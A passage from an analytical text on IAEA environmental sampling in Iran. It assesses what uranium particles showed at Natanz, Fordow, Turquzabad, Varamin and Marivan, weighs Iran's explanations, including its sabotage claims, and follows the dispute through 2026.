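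If the state blames a foreign supplier, the IAEA can look for reference samples abroad. In 2003 inspectors found depleted uranium in Tehran, in hot cells at a research reactor and at a plant for making medical isotopes. Iran, which had declared no such material, suggested that some of it came from shielded containers received from other countries. This was a reasonable explanation because depleted uranium is a common radiation shield. The IAEA compared the particles with samples taken in those countries and concluded that they could have come from the containers. Such a match proves more when the material is rarer. Many plants produce similar depleted uranium, but few produce uranium enriched to 54% with a particular amount of uranium-236.

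Inspectors can use documents and engineering knowledge to expose a weak explanation. They found traces of uranium hexafluoride in a room under the roof of the Tehran reactor building. Iran first blamed a leak from small bottles it had imported in 1991. It then admitted using the imported gas to test centrifuges, and said the traces came from other bottles, which it had filled during its own conversion experiments and stored in the room in 1997 and 1998. The IAEA said that a leaking bottle was not a technically plausible source, but that it could not take the matter further without new information.

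It is hard to rule out planting by analysing the particles alone, because someone could plant genuine material from the suspected source. Scattering a few grains on an exposed ledge would be fairly easy, but imitating the pattern that real work leaves inside ducts, drains and closed machines would be much harder. Sealed sampling kits don't protect against planting done before the visit.

### Weighing one explanation against another

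Analysts can make this reasoning explicit by estimating how likely a finding would be under each explanation. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a workshop did undeclared enrichment or that any enriched dust there came in on visitors' shoes. The swipes contain a single enriched particle, from the floor near the door. The analyst estimates a 40% chance of this result if the workshop did undeclared enrichment and a 20% chance if any enriched dust only came in on shoes. The result is twice as likely under the first explanation, so the odds of undeclared enrichment rise from even to 2:1, or a probability of about 67%.

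Now suppose the swipes pick up dozens of enriched particles from inside a ventilation duct and from several machines. The analyst puts the chance of this finding at 50% if there was undeclared work and 2% if the particles were carried in as contamination. The odds of undeclared work are then 25:1, a probability of 96%. The table also shows the result for an analyst who initially thought undeclared work was one-tenth as likely as contamination.

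| Finding | Chance if undeclared work | Chance if carried in | Even odds become | Odds of 1:10 become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particle near the door | 40% | 20% | 2:1 | 1:5 |
| Dozens in a duct and on machines | 50% | 2% | 25:1 | 2.5:1 |

These percentages are invented. In a real case they would be judgments, because nobody has a record of how often visitors carry enriched uranium into workshops. If a second analyst put the chance of finding dozens of particles under carried-in contamination at 10% instead of 2%, the finding would shift even odds to only 5:1. The analysts can't use the calculation to settle who is right, but they can use it to identify exactly what they disagree about.

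It can also mislead if an analyst counts one event several times or leaves out an explanation. Ten particles from one dirty glove are the result of a single event. An analyst who treated them as ten separate findings, each twice as likely under undeclared work, would arrive at odds of 1,024:1 from what might be one careless visitor. An analyst might also overlook contaminated second-hand machines, which could put dozens of particles in a duct too. If the chance of that is also 50%, the finding all but rules out shoes but does not help distinguish undeclared work from dirty equipment. The IAEA had to decide between those last two explanations in Iran in 2003.

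### Enriched particles in Iran, 2003 to 2008

Between March and June 2003, inspectors took baseline samples at Iran's pilot enrichment plant at Natanz. On 11 June the IAEA gave Iran the first results. Samples from the plant's chemical traps, which catch uranium hexafluoride before it can escape, contained particles of high-enriched uranium. Iran had declared no such material and said it had never enriched any uranium. According to the IAEA, Iran fed gas into the first centrifuge at the plant on 25 June, two weeks after those results. If no one had secretly run the plant earlier, the particles had come from somewhere else.

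In August, Iran said that the high-enriched uranium particles must have come from imported centrifuge parts. This contradicted its February statement that its centrifuge program was based on open publications and computer simulation. The change damaged Iran's credibility, but the new explanation was inconvenient for Iran because it meant admitting to foreign purchases. Inspectors could also test it. If Iran was right, imported parts should carry the same high-enriched uranium as the buildings, and Iranian-made parts should carry only what had rubbed off on them.

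The United States drew the opposite conclusion, that Iran had made the material itself and was working toward a weapon.

By September 2004 the IAEA had found high-enriched uranium at Natanz, Kalaye and other workshops. Most of the uranium at Natanz and Kalaye matched the contamination on the imported parts reasonably well. One distinctive group of particles, enriched to about 54% and containing uranium-236, was on the surfaces of the imported parts. The agency also calculated what an enrichment plant in the suspected country of origin would have produced. On this evidence the IAEA thought it "plausible" that the high-enriched particles at Natanz and Kalaye did not come from Iranian enrichment there.

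Engineering considerations supported the same conclusion. Making high-enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 60 centrifuge stages, and Iran said its tests at Kalaye had never gone above 1.2%. Inspectors could check that figure against recovered uranium as well as dust. In July 2004 they collected about 650 grams of uranium from the dismantled test equipment, roughly half the uranium in the 1.9 kilograms of gas Iran said it had used, and sent it for analysis.

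Several findings were harder to explain by contamination from imported parts. The imported parts carried both low-enriched and high-enriched uranium, while the parts made in Iran carried mostly low-enriched uranium. If all the dust on the Iranian parts had come from the imported ones, the mixture should have been similar. Iran's own tests could account for some of the difference, because they would have left uranium enriched to 1.2% or less. Any low-enriched particles above that level would have had to come from another source.

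Uranium enriched to 36% was also puzzling. Inspectors found it mainly in one room at Kalaye and on balancing machines, which are used to make centrifuge rotors spin evenly. Iran had moved the machines from Kalaye to a workshop called Farayand Technique. Both places seemed to hold more than trace amounts. This distribution suggests that the contamination moved with the machines, but it doesn't show how the uranium first got onto them or into the room. It could have come from a heavily contaminated imported rotor or from uranium that Iran had obtained and not declared.

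The IAEA also wanted to know how 54% particles had reached the chemical traps at Natanz before the plant started. Vacuum pumps may have drawn dust out of newly assembled machines, but the agency said it needed to investigate further.

Most of the contaminated parts came from Pakistan, where the network run by the engineer A. Q. Khan had obtained them. The IAEA shared results with Pakistan, whose own analysis indicated that some of the high-enriched uranium might have come from elsewhere, and whose inquiries suggested that some of the parts were not Pakistani. A supplier has an interest in playing down its role, so the IAEA asked to take its own swipe samples from equipment there.

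The comparison became much stronger in 2005. Nuclear Engineering International, citing the Washington Post, reported that scientists had definitively matched high-enriched uranium from Iran with centrifuge equipment that Pakistan had handed over to inspectors, but that the results for low-enriched uranium were less clear-cut. The Associated Press' *Nuclear agency tests support Iranian claims* quotes an unnamed senior Western diplomat as confirming that the high-enriched traces came from imported equipment. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, was more cautious in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*, saying that the results tended "on balance" to support a foreign origin for most of the high-enriched uranium. He credited Pakistan's active cooperation.

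Iran said that the supply network had stored the parts in another country in the mid-1990s before shipping them. Inspectors sampled that location, and in November 2005 the IAEA reported no trace of nuclear material. This is only weak evidence against Iran's account, because parts that stayed in their crates would have shed little dust, and about ten years had passed.

The documents were more helpful to Iran. Its shipping papers confirmed deliveries of centrifuge parts in 1994 and 1995. Iran also said that up to ten later meetings with the network had dealt with technical questions and the poor quality of many of the parts. One person the IAEA interviewed supported this account. One would expect used parts to be of poor quality, and they would also be more likely than new ones to carry uranium.

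The IAEA (2006) was still investigating the low-enriched particles and some of the high-enriched ones early the next year. Vacuum equipment once stored at Lavisan-Shian had meanwhile yielded particles enriched to 36% and 54%, the same levels found at the centrifuge workshops. This points to a common source but does not show whether the dust traveled with parts, tools or people. In February 2008 the IAEA found Iran's explanation for the vacuum equipment "not inconsistent" with its own data and stopped treating the question as outstanding.

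By then the IAEA had accepted that most of the high-enriched uranium had come from abroad on imported centrifuge parts. This removed the main support for the US allegation that the particles proved Iran had made bomb material. But the agency did not extend this conclusion to every particle or clear the program as a whole. The imported parts did not explain why Iran had wanted the centrifuges or hidden them for so long, and in late 2007 the agency wrote that it could not draw conclusions about the "original underlying nature" of parts of the program.

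### Fordow, January 2023

Twenty years after the first finds at Natanz, inspectors found uranium particles enriched to an even higher level at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant that Iran had declared. Everyone accepted that Iran had enriched the uranium there, so the question was whether it had meant to reach that level.

In November 2022 Iran began making 60% enriched uranium at Fordow by feeding uranium enriched to 5% into two connected cascades, or groups of linked centrifuges, of the advanced IR-6 type. During an unannounced inspection on 21 January 2023, inspectors saw that Iran had connected the cascades in a way substantially different from its declaration. Iran said it had made the change on 16 January, after an unannounced inspection earlier that day (IAEA 2023).

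The agency told Iran that it should have declared the change in advance. The Iranian Foreign Ministry replied that nothing new had happened that contradicted the information Iran had already supplied. That reply is hard to reconcile with the updated design information Iran gave the IAEA on 25 February.

On 22 January inspectors took environmental samples at the point where operators sample the finished product. The samples contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, close to the roughly 90% usually called weapons grade. In a joint statement published by the UK government as *Safeguards agreement with Iran*, Britain, France and Germany called this "grossly inconsistent" with the declared level.

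Iran replied in a letter of 20 February that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred while it was starting up 60% production in November or while workers were replacing the cylinder that supplied the gas. Such fluctuations can happen because the enrichment at the top of a cascade depends partly on how quickly gas flows through. If the supply drops or operators draw off the product more slowly, the gas spends longer in the centrifuges and they separate it further. Both starting up and changing a cylinder can disturb the flow.

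The size of the fluctuation was more surprising. Uranium enriched to 60% has 1.5 atoms of uranium-235 for each atom of uranium-238, and at 83.7% it has 5.1, so the cascades would have had to raise the ratio to more than three times its intended value, at least briefly. Daily Maverick (2023) notes that such spikes can occur but describes this one as relatively large.

Dating the particles would not have helped, because even for weapons-grade uranium, the method cannot reliably distinguish material made in November from material made in January. The IAEA therefore had to look at the product and the plant's records.

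On 26 February inspectors sampled the cylinder that had been collecting the 60% product since November and found that its contents were still enriched to no more than 60%. About two weeks earlier, the agency had verified total production of 19.2 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride. If one kilogram of that had been at 83.7% and the rest at exactly 60%, the mixture would have been at about 61.2%. Ten grams at 83.7% would have raised it only to 60.01%, and a larger amount could have gone unnoticed if the rest was slightly below 60%. The sample was therefore good evidence that no large quantity of 83.7% uranium had gone into the normal product, but it could not rule out brief production at that level or product collected in a different cylinder.

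Iran also provided operating data during several meetings in February and March. The IAEA compared these with its own measurements and other information. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), the agency wrote to Iran on 30 March that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that the agency had no further questions "at this stage." The IAEA had found no sign that Iran had collected uranium enriched above 60%.

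To check for diversion, inspectors still had to count and measure the plant's whole inventory, which they did in late April and early May. The first results from comparing this inventory with Iran's accounts gave no indication that any declared material was missing. In September the IAEA (2023) wrote that it had "accepted" Iran's explanation, a firmer word than it had used in the spring.

Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2023), in *The IAEA's Iran NPT Safeguards Report*, agree that the high level appears to have been a one-time occurrence. They object that this does not resolve whether Iran produced the material on purpose, and they are right, because a brief, deliberate test could leave the same particles as an accident. Iran rearranged the cascades just after inspectors had left, which is a reason for suspicion, although its explanation involved the November start-up or a cylinder change,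 not the rearrangement. The IAEA had good grounds for closing the narrower question of whether Iran had built up a stock above 60%, but it had much less evidence about what the operators intended.

Continuous enrichment monitoring by an independent instrument would have narrowed the dispute, because it could show how long a spike lasted and whether it happened again. Albright and colleagues note that Iran first allowed the IAEA to install such a monitor at Fordow in 2023, after the particles had appeared.

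### Why a particle gives a level but not an amount

A correctly measured particle enriched to 83.7% proves that some uranium reached at least that level, because mixing with less enriched gas or clumping with less enriched particles could only have lowered the figure.

Inspectors can learn almost nothing about quantity from a particle, because a single milligram of uranium can form many millions of particles. A well-sealed plant that made 25 kilograms of high-enriched uranium might lose a milligram, and so might a laboratory that made a gram and dropped a little of it. Inspectors therefore cannot determine from particle counts whether a host made enough for a bomb.

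A particle also does not show how long the process ran at that level. In earlier Iranian laser experiments, a foreign laboratory that took part found that the highest average enrichment was 8%, with a peak of 13%. A particle from the peak would have been at 13%, although the product as a whole was less enriched and amounted to only milligrams.

WISH-TV's *UN report* says that the IAEA's first report on Fordow mentioned only "particles," which suggested that Iran was not building a stockpile above 60%. The word alone is weak evidence of this, because inspectors would also find particles in a plant that was building one. The stronger evidence came from the cylinder and the inventory, which inspectors could examine because Iran had declared the plant and let them in.

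## The disputed traces at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan

Inspectors at Fordow could test Iran's explanation against a gas cylinder, an inventory and operating data, but they had nothing comparable at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, which Iran had never declared. Their samples from all three contained processed uranium, and nearly eight years after the first visit, Iran and the IAEA still disagree about how the uranium got there.

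The main dates come from the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), an assessment the Board requested in November 2024.

| Site | IAEA first raised it with Iran | Inspectors' visit | Clearing | Uranium found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | January 2019 | 22 February 2019 | Containers and ground, July 2018 to February 2019 | Natural, slightly depleted, and enriched up to 18% |
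| Varamin | August 2019 | 28 September 2020 | Most buildings, January to May 2004 | Natural |
| Marivan | July 2019 | 27 August 2020 | Support buildings, July to December 2019; control bunker, December 2020 to January 2021 | Depleted |

### Turquzabad: the tip and the cleanup

In May 2018 Israel disclosed that it had seized files on Iran's former weapons program from a building in Tehran. On 27 September Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly about a second site, a warehouse in the city's Turquzabad district. He said it had held as much as 300 tons of equipment in 15 shipping containers, along with 15 kilograms of radioactive material that Iran had since scattered around Tehran.

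By then most of the containers had gone. *Presence of Undeclared Natural Uranium at the Turquz-Abad Nuclear Weaponization Storage Location* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2019) says that Israel had told the IAEA about the site during the summer, while containers were still there, and calls the agency's failure to request a visit a lost opportunity. The IAEA says it studied the claims and watched the site by satellite, but could not confirm them at first and so did not raise them with Iran. Its caution is understandable, since an agency that demands access on one government's word can become that government's tool. But the delay hurt the investigation, because the containers would have been far better to swipe than the ground they had stood on.

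The clearing continued after the speech. In satellite images, Albright and colleagues saw a layer of tan soil or crushed rock appear in mid-December 2018 where containers had stood and where someone had apparently burned things earlier that year. Rubble began to cover the new layer around 26 December, and the piles were largest on 19 February 2019, three days before the inspectors came. The rubble was gone by October. Albright and colleagues believe Iran was trying to defeat the sampling. According to the Permanent Mission of Iran in Vienna, the tenant made minor changes to the land at the landlord's request before handing it back. That would explain the leveling of the yard better than the rubble.

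Inspectors gained access quickly. In January 2019 the IAEA asked whether Iran had kept nuclear material at the site, and Iran said it had not. The agency followed up in February with questions about the containers, and Iran admitted inspectors later that month under the Additional Protocol.

### Turquzabad: the particles

The results came out in stages, which is why accounts of the highest enrichment level differ. The IAEA first reported only natural uranium, whose composition suggested that it came from conversion. In November 2019 Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesperson for Iran's atomic energy organization, said there was no enriched uranium contamination at the site, which was consistent with the IAEA's announcement. Further analysis of the same samples revealed particles with altered isotopic composition. Some were low-enriched and contained uranium-236, and others were slightly depleted.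 The IAEA told Iran about them on 2 September 2020. In May 2025 it added that some of the low-enriched particles contained 18% uranium-235. That is consistent with the earlier description, since anything under 20% counts as low-enriched.

In its 2020 letter, which it described in a report the next year, the IAEA noted that these altered particles resembled the ones that had come into Iran on imported centrifuge parts. The IAEA has not concluded that the containers held old centrifuge equipment, though that is an obvious guess. It wrote in 2022 that the particles must have come from "another unknown location," and in 2025 it still had no assessment of where the low-enriched ones came from.

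Two particles of uranium oxide reportedly dated from no later than 2004, according to Albright and colleagues, who rely on a trade newsletter that cited diplomats. Such a date is possible only for a large particle. If an instrument counts 1% of the atoms, as assumed earlier, a natural uranium particle 10 micrometers across would give about 290 thorium counts after 15 years, enough to date it to within about a year, while a one-micrometer particle would give 0.3. The published accounts do not give the particles' sizes or the margin of error. Leftover thorium could also make the uranium look older than it was, an error that would count against Iran. In its 2022 and 2025 assessments of the site, the IAEA relied on composition instead of these dates.

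### The scrap-yard account

Iran first answered publicly that "particles can fly anywhere" and that a private company owned the warehouse. It then told the IAEA that the place was a scrap-metal yard that might have received equipment from declared nuclear sites. FDD (2019), a Washington think tank, reports a version in which the scrap came from Iran's Gchine uranium mine and mill. In the version the IAEA describes, the uranium production plant at Bandar Abbas had sold a piece of equipment once used at the uranium conversion plant in Isfahan, which might have ended up at Turquzabad.

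Inspectors could test the story by taking samples at both plants. The uranium-rich particles from Turquzabad lacked key impurities that are common at Bandar Abbas, so the IAEA judged the explanation "not technically credible." Equipment from the Isfahan plant could have carried purer uranium, but it should also have picked up some dust at Bandar Abbas if it had been there. Albright and colleagues add that the Bandar Abbas plant did not begin full operations until 2006, too late for uranium purified by 2004. The missing impurities are the better argument because they do not depend on the reported dates. Neither version of the scrap story explains the enriched particles.

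The IAEA believes that workers dismantled some of the containers at the site in 2018 and that others were taken away intact to an unknown destination. According to the IAEA, Iran said in 2022 that it could not say where the containers or their contents were. By 2025 Iran was saying that all of them had gone to a smelter as scrap, and in April it showed the agency a video of how quickly such a container can be taken apart. The IAEA replied that satellite images did not fully support this account. Iran also suggested a visit to the smelter, and the agency was willing to go but pointed out that a visit would not explain the uranium at Turquzabad or establish what had happened to the containers' contents.

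### A match with a laboratory in Tehran

The most specific finding at Turquzabad came years after the visit. Between 1995 and 2000, Iran made natural uranium metal at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories in Tehran, almost all of it from uranium tetrafluoride imported from a single foreign source. The imported material contained a trace of uranium-236, which the export papers recorded and the IAEA later confirmed. This trace and the uranium-234 level together give the material a recognizable signature. Iran declared the experiments only in 2003, and the leftover material then stayed under IAEA seal.

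In March 2022 Iran dissolved the leftovers at the Isfahan conversion plant while the IAEA monitored the work. Iran declared that they contained 302.7 kilograms of natural uranium. The IAEA found natural uranium particles with the laboratory's signature in samples from both this operation and Turquzabad. It concluded that some of the material used at the laboratory, or equipment contaminated with it, had been at Turquzabad. This match is much stronger evidence than one between two ordinary samples of natural uranium, which normally contains almost no uranium-236. However, other customers of the same supplier could have uranium with the same signature, and the IAEA has not published the ratios or their margins of error.

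The operation also exposed a gap in Iran's accounts. The dissolved uranium contained less uranium-236 than it should have, so other uranium must have entered the tanks. To use invented figures, suppose a tank contains 300 kilograms of uranium and its uranium-236 level is 5% below the signature. Then 5%, or 15 kilograms, came from elsewhere, and only 285 kilograms from the laboratory. If Iran had declared 300 kilograms from the laboratory, 15 would be missing. The IAEA used the same reasoning to find that the real leftovers held less uranium than Iran had declared, by far more than measurement error could explain.

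Iran says the tanks already contained an unknown amount of uranium from earlier work, which it describes as common at the plant. That may well explain the extra uranium, but not the shortfall in what came from the laboratory. Iran also argues that nothing can be missing because the leftovers were under seal. The seals are good evidence that nobody removed uranium after 2003, but the starting amount is unconfirmed because inspectors could not accurately measure the uranium in the waste at the time and relied on Iran's figures. Iran submitted corrected accounts in February 2024 but withdrew them that October.

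### Varamin

The IAEA identified Varamin by comparing photographs taken on the ground with satellite images. It sent Iran questions in August 2019 and got no answers. In January 2020 it asked for access to Varamin and Marivan, and Iran refused. The Board called on Iran to cooperate in June, and in August Grossi went to Tehran and agreed with Iran on both visits. Reuters' *IAEA Found Uranium Traces at Two Sites Iran Barred It From* puts the delay at seven months. The delay probably made little difference to the samples at Varamin, because most of the buildings had been gone for 16 years.

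The samples contained processed natural uranium. Iran gave no explanation until March 2022, when it said that the site had produced sodium sulphate, an industrial salt, until 2004. The IAEA replied that neither its samples nor satellite images from 1999 to 2004 supported this. Iran's mission in Vienna responded that failing to find the salt "does not necessarily indicate the absence" of its production.

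Iran is right on that narrow point, because sodium sulphate dissolves easily in water and 16 years of rain could have washed it away. The satellite images are better evidence because the weather cannot have changed them, but the IAEA has not published its analysis. Even if Iran could prove that the sodium sulphate works existed, it would still have to explain the particles, because such a works would not produce processed uranium.

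The two sides also disagree about how much was cleared. Iran says the changes affected only one building, which it planned to use for something else. The IAEA says most of the buildings were demolished and the ground was scraped. Unlike most of the dispute, this should be easy to settle with old commercial satellite images.

The IAEA assesses that Varamin was a pilot plant that turned uranium ore into uranium oxide between 1999 and 2003 and possibly made small amounts of uranium hexafluoride. The particles fit this assessment, but they do not show how large the plant was or whether it made hexafluoride. The agency relies on other information for the equipment, which it says included small, heavily contaminated hexafluoride cylinders, solvents for extracting uranium and chemicals containing fluorine. It says Iran shipped everything out in 13 containers and classed five of them as "essential."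 Iran complains that the IAEA had never asked about the cylinders before and gave no documents to support its claim.

The IAEA believes these containers eventually went to Turquzabad. Iran says this rests on a single poor-quality satellite image, but the agency says the samples from both sites support it. Both sites had processed natural uranium, as one would expect if the containers had moved to Turquzabad. This is weaker evidence than the match with the Tehran laboratory, because no similarly distinctive feature is known to link the two sets of particles.

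### Marivan

The site that the IAEA calls Marivan is near Abadeh, in southern Iran. It has an outdoor area for testing explosives and a support area nearby. The agency had photographs of the tests and located the site by matching the mountains in the background with satellite images.

Demolition began in the support area at Turquzabad in July 2019, immediately after the IAEA gave Iran its results from the site. On 17 July the agency asked Iran to stop, but the demolition continued until December. The timing is suspicious. Iran said in 2022 that a government ministry had sold the area to a private buyer, who pulled down the buildings for their metal. In 2025 it blamed scavengers. It also said that all the debris was still there when the inspectors arrived, and that a senior IAEA official on the visit had agreed that this was not sanitization. The IAEA nevertheless lists the demolition as consistent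 with sanitization. If Iran is right about the debris, inspectors could still sample it, so the demolition did much less damage to the evidence than it might have.

The samples from the support area contained depleted uranium. In August 2021 Iran told the IAEA that the buildings had served a mine, which an organization from another country had run until 1994, and that nobody had been active there between then and 2018. Satellite images contradicted the claim that the site had been inactive. The IAEA also asked the other country, which it does not name, and that country replied in October 2021 that Iran's account contained "no information indicating a link" between the organization's work and the particles. The reply did not deny that the organization had brought depleted uranium to Iran, and the country had no reason to accept blame voluntarily.

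In 2022 Iran said it had never produced material of this type, and its only new explanation was sabotage. It later returned to the mine as an explanation, suggesting that the particles came from the other country's operations there in the 1960s and 1970s. In May 2023 the IAEA accepted this as a "possible explanation," according to JNS's *IAEA closes two probes into Iran nuclear program*, and said it had no more questions.

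The mine is a possible explanation for the particles, though "possible" is a low standard. Foreign equipment could have brought depleted uranium to the site as radiation shielding. But the same material would also suit the small neutron sources that the IAEA believes Iran planned to make at Marivan, so the particles fit either explanation. In these devices, an explosion squeezes a little uranium with other material to release the neutrons that start a chain reaction.

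Inspectors can also learn little about what happened on the test range from depleted uranium in the support area. The IAEA's conclusions about the range come from other evidence. It assesses that Iran carried out several explosive tests there in 2003 and that four of them used full-scale hemispherical implosion systems. It says that on 15 April 2003 Iran also tested a blast shield for neutron detectors that Iran planned to use in later tests. The IAEA does not know whether those later tests took place.

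Iran said that the bunkers at the range sheltered crews disposing of old munitions. The IAEA found this implausible because the range was large enough for the crews to stand farther away. Iran also said the agency's photographs of the bunkers were fabricated, but they matched the satellite images and what inspectors saw in 2020.

### "No longer outstanding" and resolved

The National's *Iran has resolved two inquiries from inspectors, IAEA report says* (2023) listed Marivan among the matters Iran had "resolved," but the IAEA had said only that the matter was "no longer outstanding at this stage." The agency explained in May 2025 that this phrase means it has used every measure available to it and has no further questions except those Iran has not answered. An issue is resolved only when the agency has established what happened and, if nuclear material was involved, where it went.

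The IAEA can stop treating an issue as outstanding even after finding against the state. In March 2022 it dropped Lavisan-Shian, the razed military site in Tehran, from its list of outstanding issues, although it had just concluded that Iran had drilled and processed undeclared uranium metal there. The Institute for Science and International Security (2023) describes this as a breach of Iran's safeguards obligations.

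Murphy reports that by the time the IAEA said in September 2026 that it had resolved its questions in Syria, the new government had supplied the missing accounts and design information, and the uranium was under IAEA seals and cameras. In the Iranian cases, the agency does not know where the uranium is.

### The May 2025 assessment

Until May 2025, the IAEA had dealt with the Iranian sites largely one by one. That month it concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan, and possibly other places, had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear program that ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. It assessed that Iran had kept leftovers from the program at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. Albright and colleagues identify the program as the Amad Plan, Iran's effort to develop nuclear weapons, which formally ended in 2003. The IAEA also wrote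 that it had no credible indication that such a program was continuing.

The particles support some of these conclusions much better than others:

| Conclusion | Evidence from particles | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Processed uranium reached all three sampled sites | Direct | None needed |
| Turquzabad held material from the Tehran laboratory | Matching isotopes | Satellite images of containers coming and going |
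| Varamin's containers went to Turquzabad | Consistent | Satellite images and information about the containers |
| Varamin was a pilot conversion plant | Consistent | Photographs and details of the equipment |
| Iran tested implosion systems at Marivan | None | Photographs and other information, matched to the terrain |
| The sites belonged to one program | Indirect | Organizational links and shared equipment |

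The shared equipment includes identical housings for neutron detectors, which the IAEA says Iran developed at Lavisan-Shian and used in a test at Marivan. The organizational link is that the Physics Research Center, based at Lavisan-Shian, set up Varamin in 1997. Particles from environmental samples could not have established either fact.

Outsiders cannot check most of the documents because the IAEA has not published them, and some came from other governments, but the samples provide a partial check. The agency used its information to choose three undeclared places, and inspectors found processed uranium at all three. If the information was false, that would be a remarkable coincidence, unless the mine explains the uranium at Marivan and whoever supplied the false information also planted uranium at the other two sites. Iran's charge of forgery therefore depends heavily on its charge of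 sabotage. But uranium at a site does not confirm everything in a document about it. A genuine file on a small conversion plant could still exaggerate the plant's purpose.

The IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, but did not include Marivan in that finding. It could not determine whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared stock or kept outside safeguards.

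### Iran's reply

The Permanent Mission of Iran in Vienna answered on 3 June 2025 that Iran has never had any undeclared nuclear material or activities. It said that security authorities had found new signs of sabotage at Turquzabad and Varamin. On 28 May, Iranian officials had told the IAEA that a secret network of Iranians, some with dual nationality, had worked with citizens of at least three named countries to discredit Iran. They suggested that the network had planted the uranium, and presented official documents in Persian, information from Western media and printouts of two emails. The IAEA said this was not enough to change its assessment. Iran replied that its investigation was continuing and that it was ready to provide more information.

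Iran's second objection is that the main conclusions come entirely from forged or unverified material supplied by Israel, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and which Iran accuses of sabotaging its facilities and killing its scientists. Israel has an obvious interest in damaging Iran's standing, so its material needs independent support. The samples provide that support for the presence of uranium, but support for the implosion tests comes mainly from satellite images and inspectors' observations. These can confirm that the photographs show a real place, but not what the people there were doing.

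The IAEA and Iran disagree about what Iran has had a chance to answer. The IAEA says it gave Iran detailed information, including photographs, with its questions in 2019, but Iran denies that the information was detailed. Iran also says it first learned of several claims from the 2025 assessment, including the conclusion about a structured program and the match with the Tehran laboratory. The IAEA says it had told Iran about the match, but only recently, and that Iran might need more time to respond. Iran's complaint about late notice is fair, and its lack of an answer about the match in June 2025 should count for little, but it was silent on the 2019 questions for years.

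Iran also argues that the IAEA has reopened closed matters. In December 2015, after the nuclear deal, the Board ended its consideration of Iran's past nuclear work. Iran adds that the Board's November 2024 resolution mentioned only two locations, yet the agency devoted nine pages of its 22-page report to four, including two that were no longer outstanding. The IAEA says the Board had asked about "past and present outstanding issues," which is broad enough to cover all four. The 2015 decision also cannot have settled what particles that inspectors collected in 2019 and 2020 meant. Still, the IAEA's phrase "no longer outstanding" invites misunderstanding, because readers could reasonably expect a matter described that way not to come up again.

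Finally, Iran stresses that the case concerns a limited amount of material from more than 20 years ago, and that the IAEA had found no diversion of declared material and no sign that the old program was continuing. Those points are correct, and they matter for judging how dangerous the findings were in 2025. But Iran still has a duty to account for the material, no matter how much time has passed.

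### What would support the sabotage claim

The IAEA cannot dismiss sabotage without considering it, because hostile governments have tried hard to disrupt Iran's nuclear program and a few particles are easy to carry. The simplest proof would be a recording of someone planting the particles. Inspectors noticed an unusual number of security cameras at a warehouse in Turquzabad and asked whether the cameras had recorded anything. Iran said the cameras went up only after Netanyahu's speech on 27 September 2018. The IAEA says photographs, including some in Iranian media, show them there earlier. Iran denies that its media carried any such photographs and says the agency should have shown them to it. The IAEA could settle this by publishing the photographs with their dates.

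If Iran is right about the cameras, they should have recorded anyone who entered their view between late September and the inspectors' arrival in February. A saboteur would more likely have come before the speech, when containers were still in the yard or leaving it. The evidence to look for would then be guard rosters, entry logs and witness statements from that summer.

The isotopes also limit who could have planted the particles. A saboteur would have needed uranium with the signature of the Tehran laboratory and material enriched to as much as 18%, though one contaminated machine could have supplied several kinds of particle. The laboratory's leftovers had been under seal since 2003, but an insider might have taken some earlier, or a foreign government might have obtained some from the original supplier. Iran says the network included Iranians, which makes an inside source more plausible,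 but Iran would have to show that uranium or contaminated equipment had gone missing.

The IAEA describes the contamination at Turquzabad as heavy and widespread and takes this as a sign that nuclear material was present there. A saboteur could imitate that by scattering enough dust, but could not easily contaminate the inside of closed containers. Iran says it melted down all the missing containers. If it could produce them, and their interiors were clean while the ground beneath them was contaminated, that would be strong evidence in its favor.

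If the particles from Varamin are large enough to date, dating them could help Iran's case. A particle purified in 2015, for example, could not have come from a plant that closed in 2003, so it would point to a later source, perhaps a saboteur. An old date would not rule out sabotage, because someone could have left old uranium there.

As of June 2025, Iran had made no such evidence public. The sabotage claim could be true, but Iran made it after other explanations had failed. At Marivan, Iran then returned to its explanation involving the mine, which suggests that it did not find sabotage convincing there either.

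### The case since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several sites, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The Board did not find that Iran was building a weapon. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day.

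In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, but these covered only declared facilities and material, so they would not have let inspectors return to Turquzabad or Varamin. Iran ended the agreement that November. The IAEA has had no complementary access anywhere in the country since Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. To take new samples at the three sites, it would need Iran to apply the protocol again, agree to a special inspection or invite inspectors voluntarily.

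The June 2025 bombing has also made the missing uranium harder to investigate. It hit the Isfahan conversion plant, where Iran had dissolved leftover material from the Tehran laboratory, but not the laboratory itself. The IAEA still has its earlier measurements, but it does not know the condition of the plant or the uranium there.

In June 2026 the IAEA again listed the matters in its 2025 assessment as unresolved, and in September it reported no progress in Iran. By November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany were accusing Iran of "stonewalling" over access to the bombed sites, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). In early December 2026, Turquzabad and Varamin were still outstanding, and Marivan was no longer outstanding but had not been resolved.

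## Work that leaves no nuclear trace: Parchin

At Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, inspectors found uranium that Iran had to explain. But much of the work on a nuclear weapon uses no uranium or plutonium, so particle analysis cannot reveal it however soon inspectors arrive. The IAEA faced this limit at Parchin, a military explosives complex about 30 kilometers southeast of Tehran, where it suspected that Iran had tested weapon components in a large steel chamber. Samples from the suspect building in 2015 contained only two particles that looked like processed uranium, and commentators have cited them as evidence both for and against the suspicion.

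### Weapons work without nuclear material

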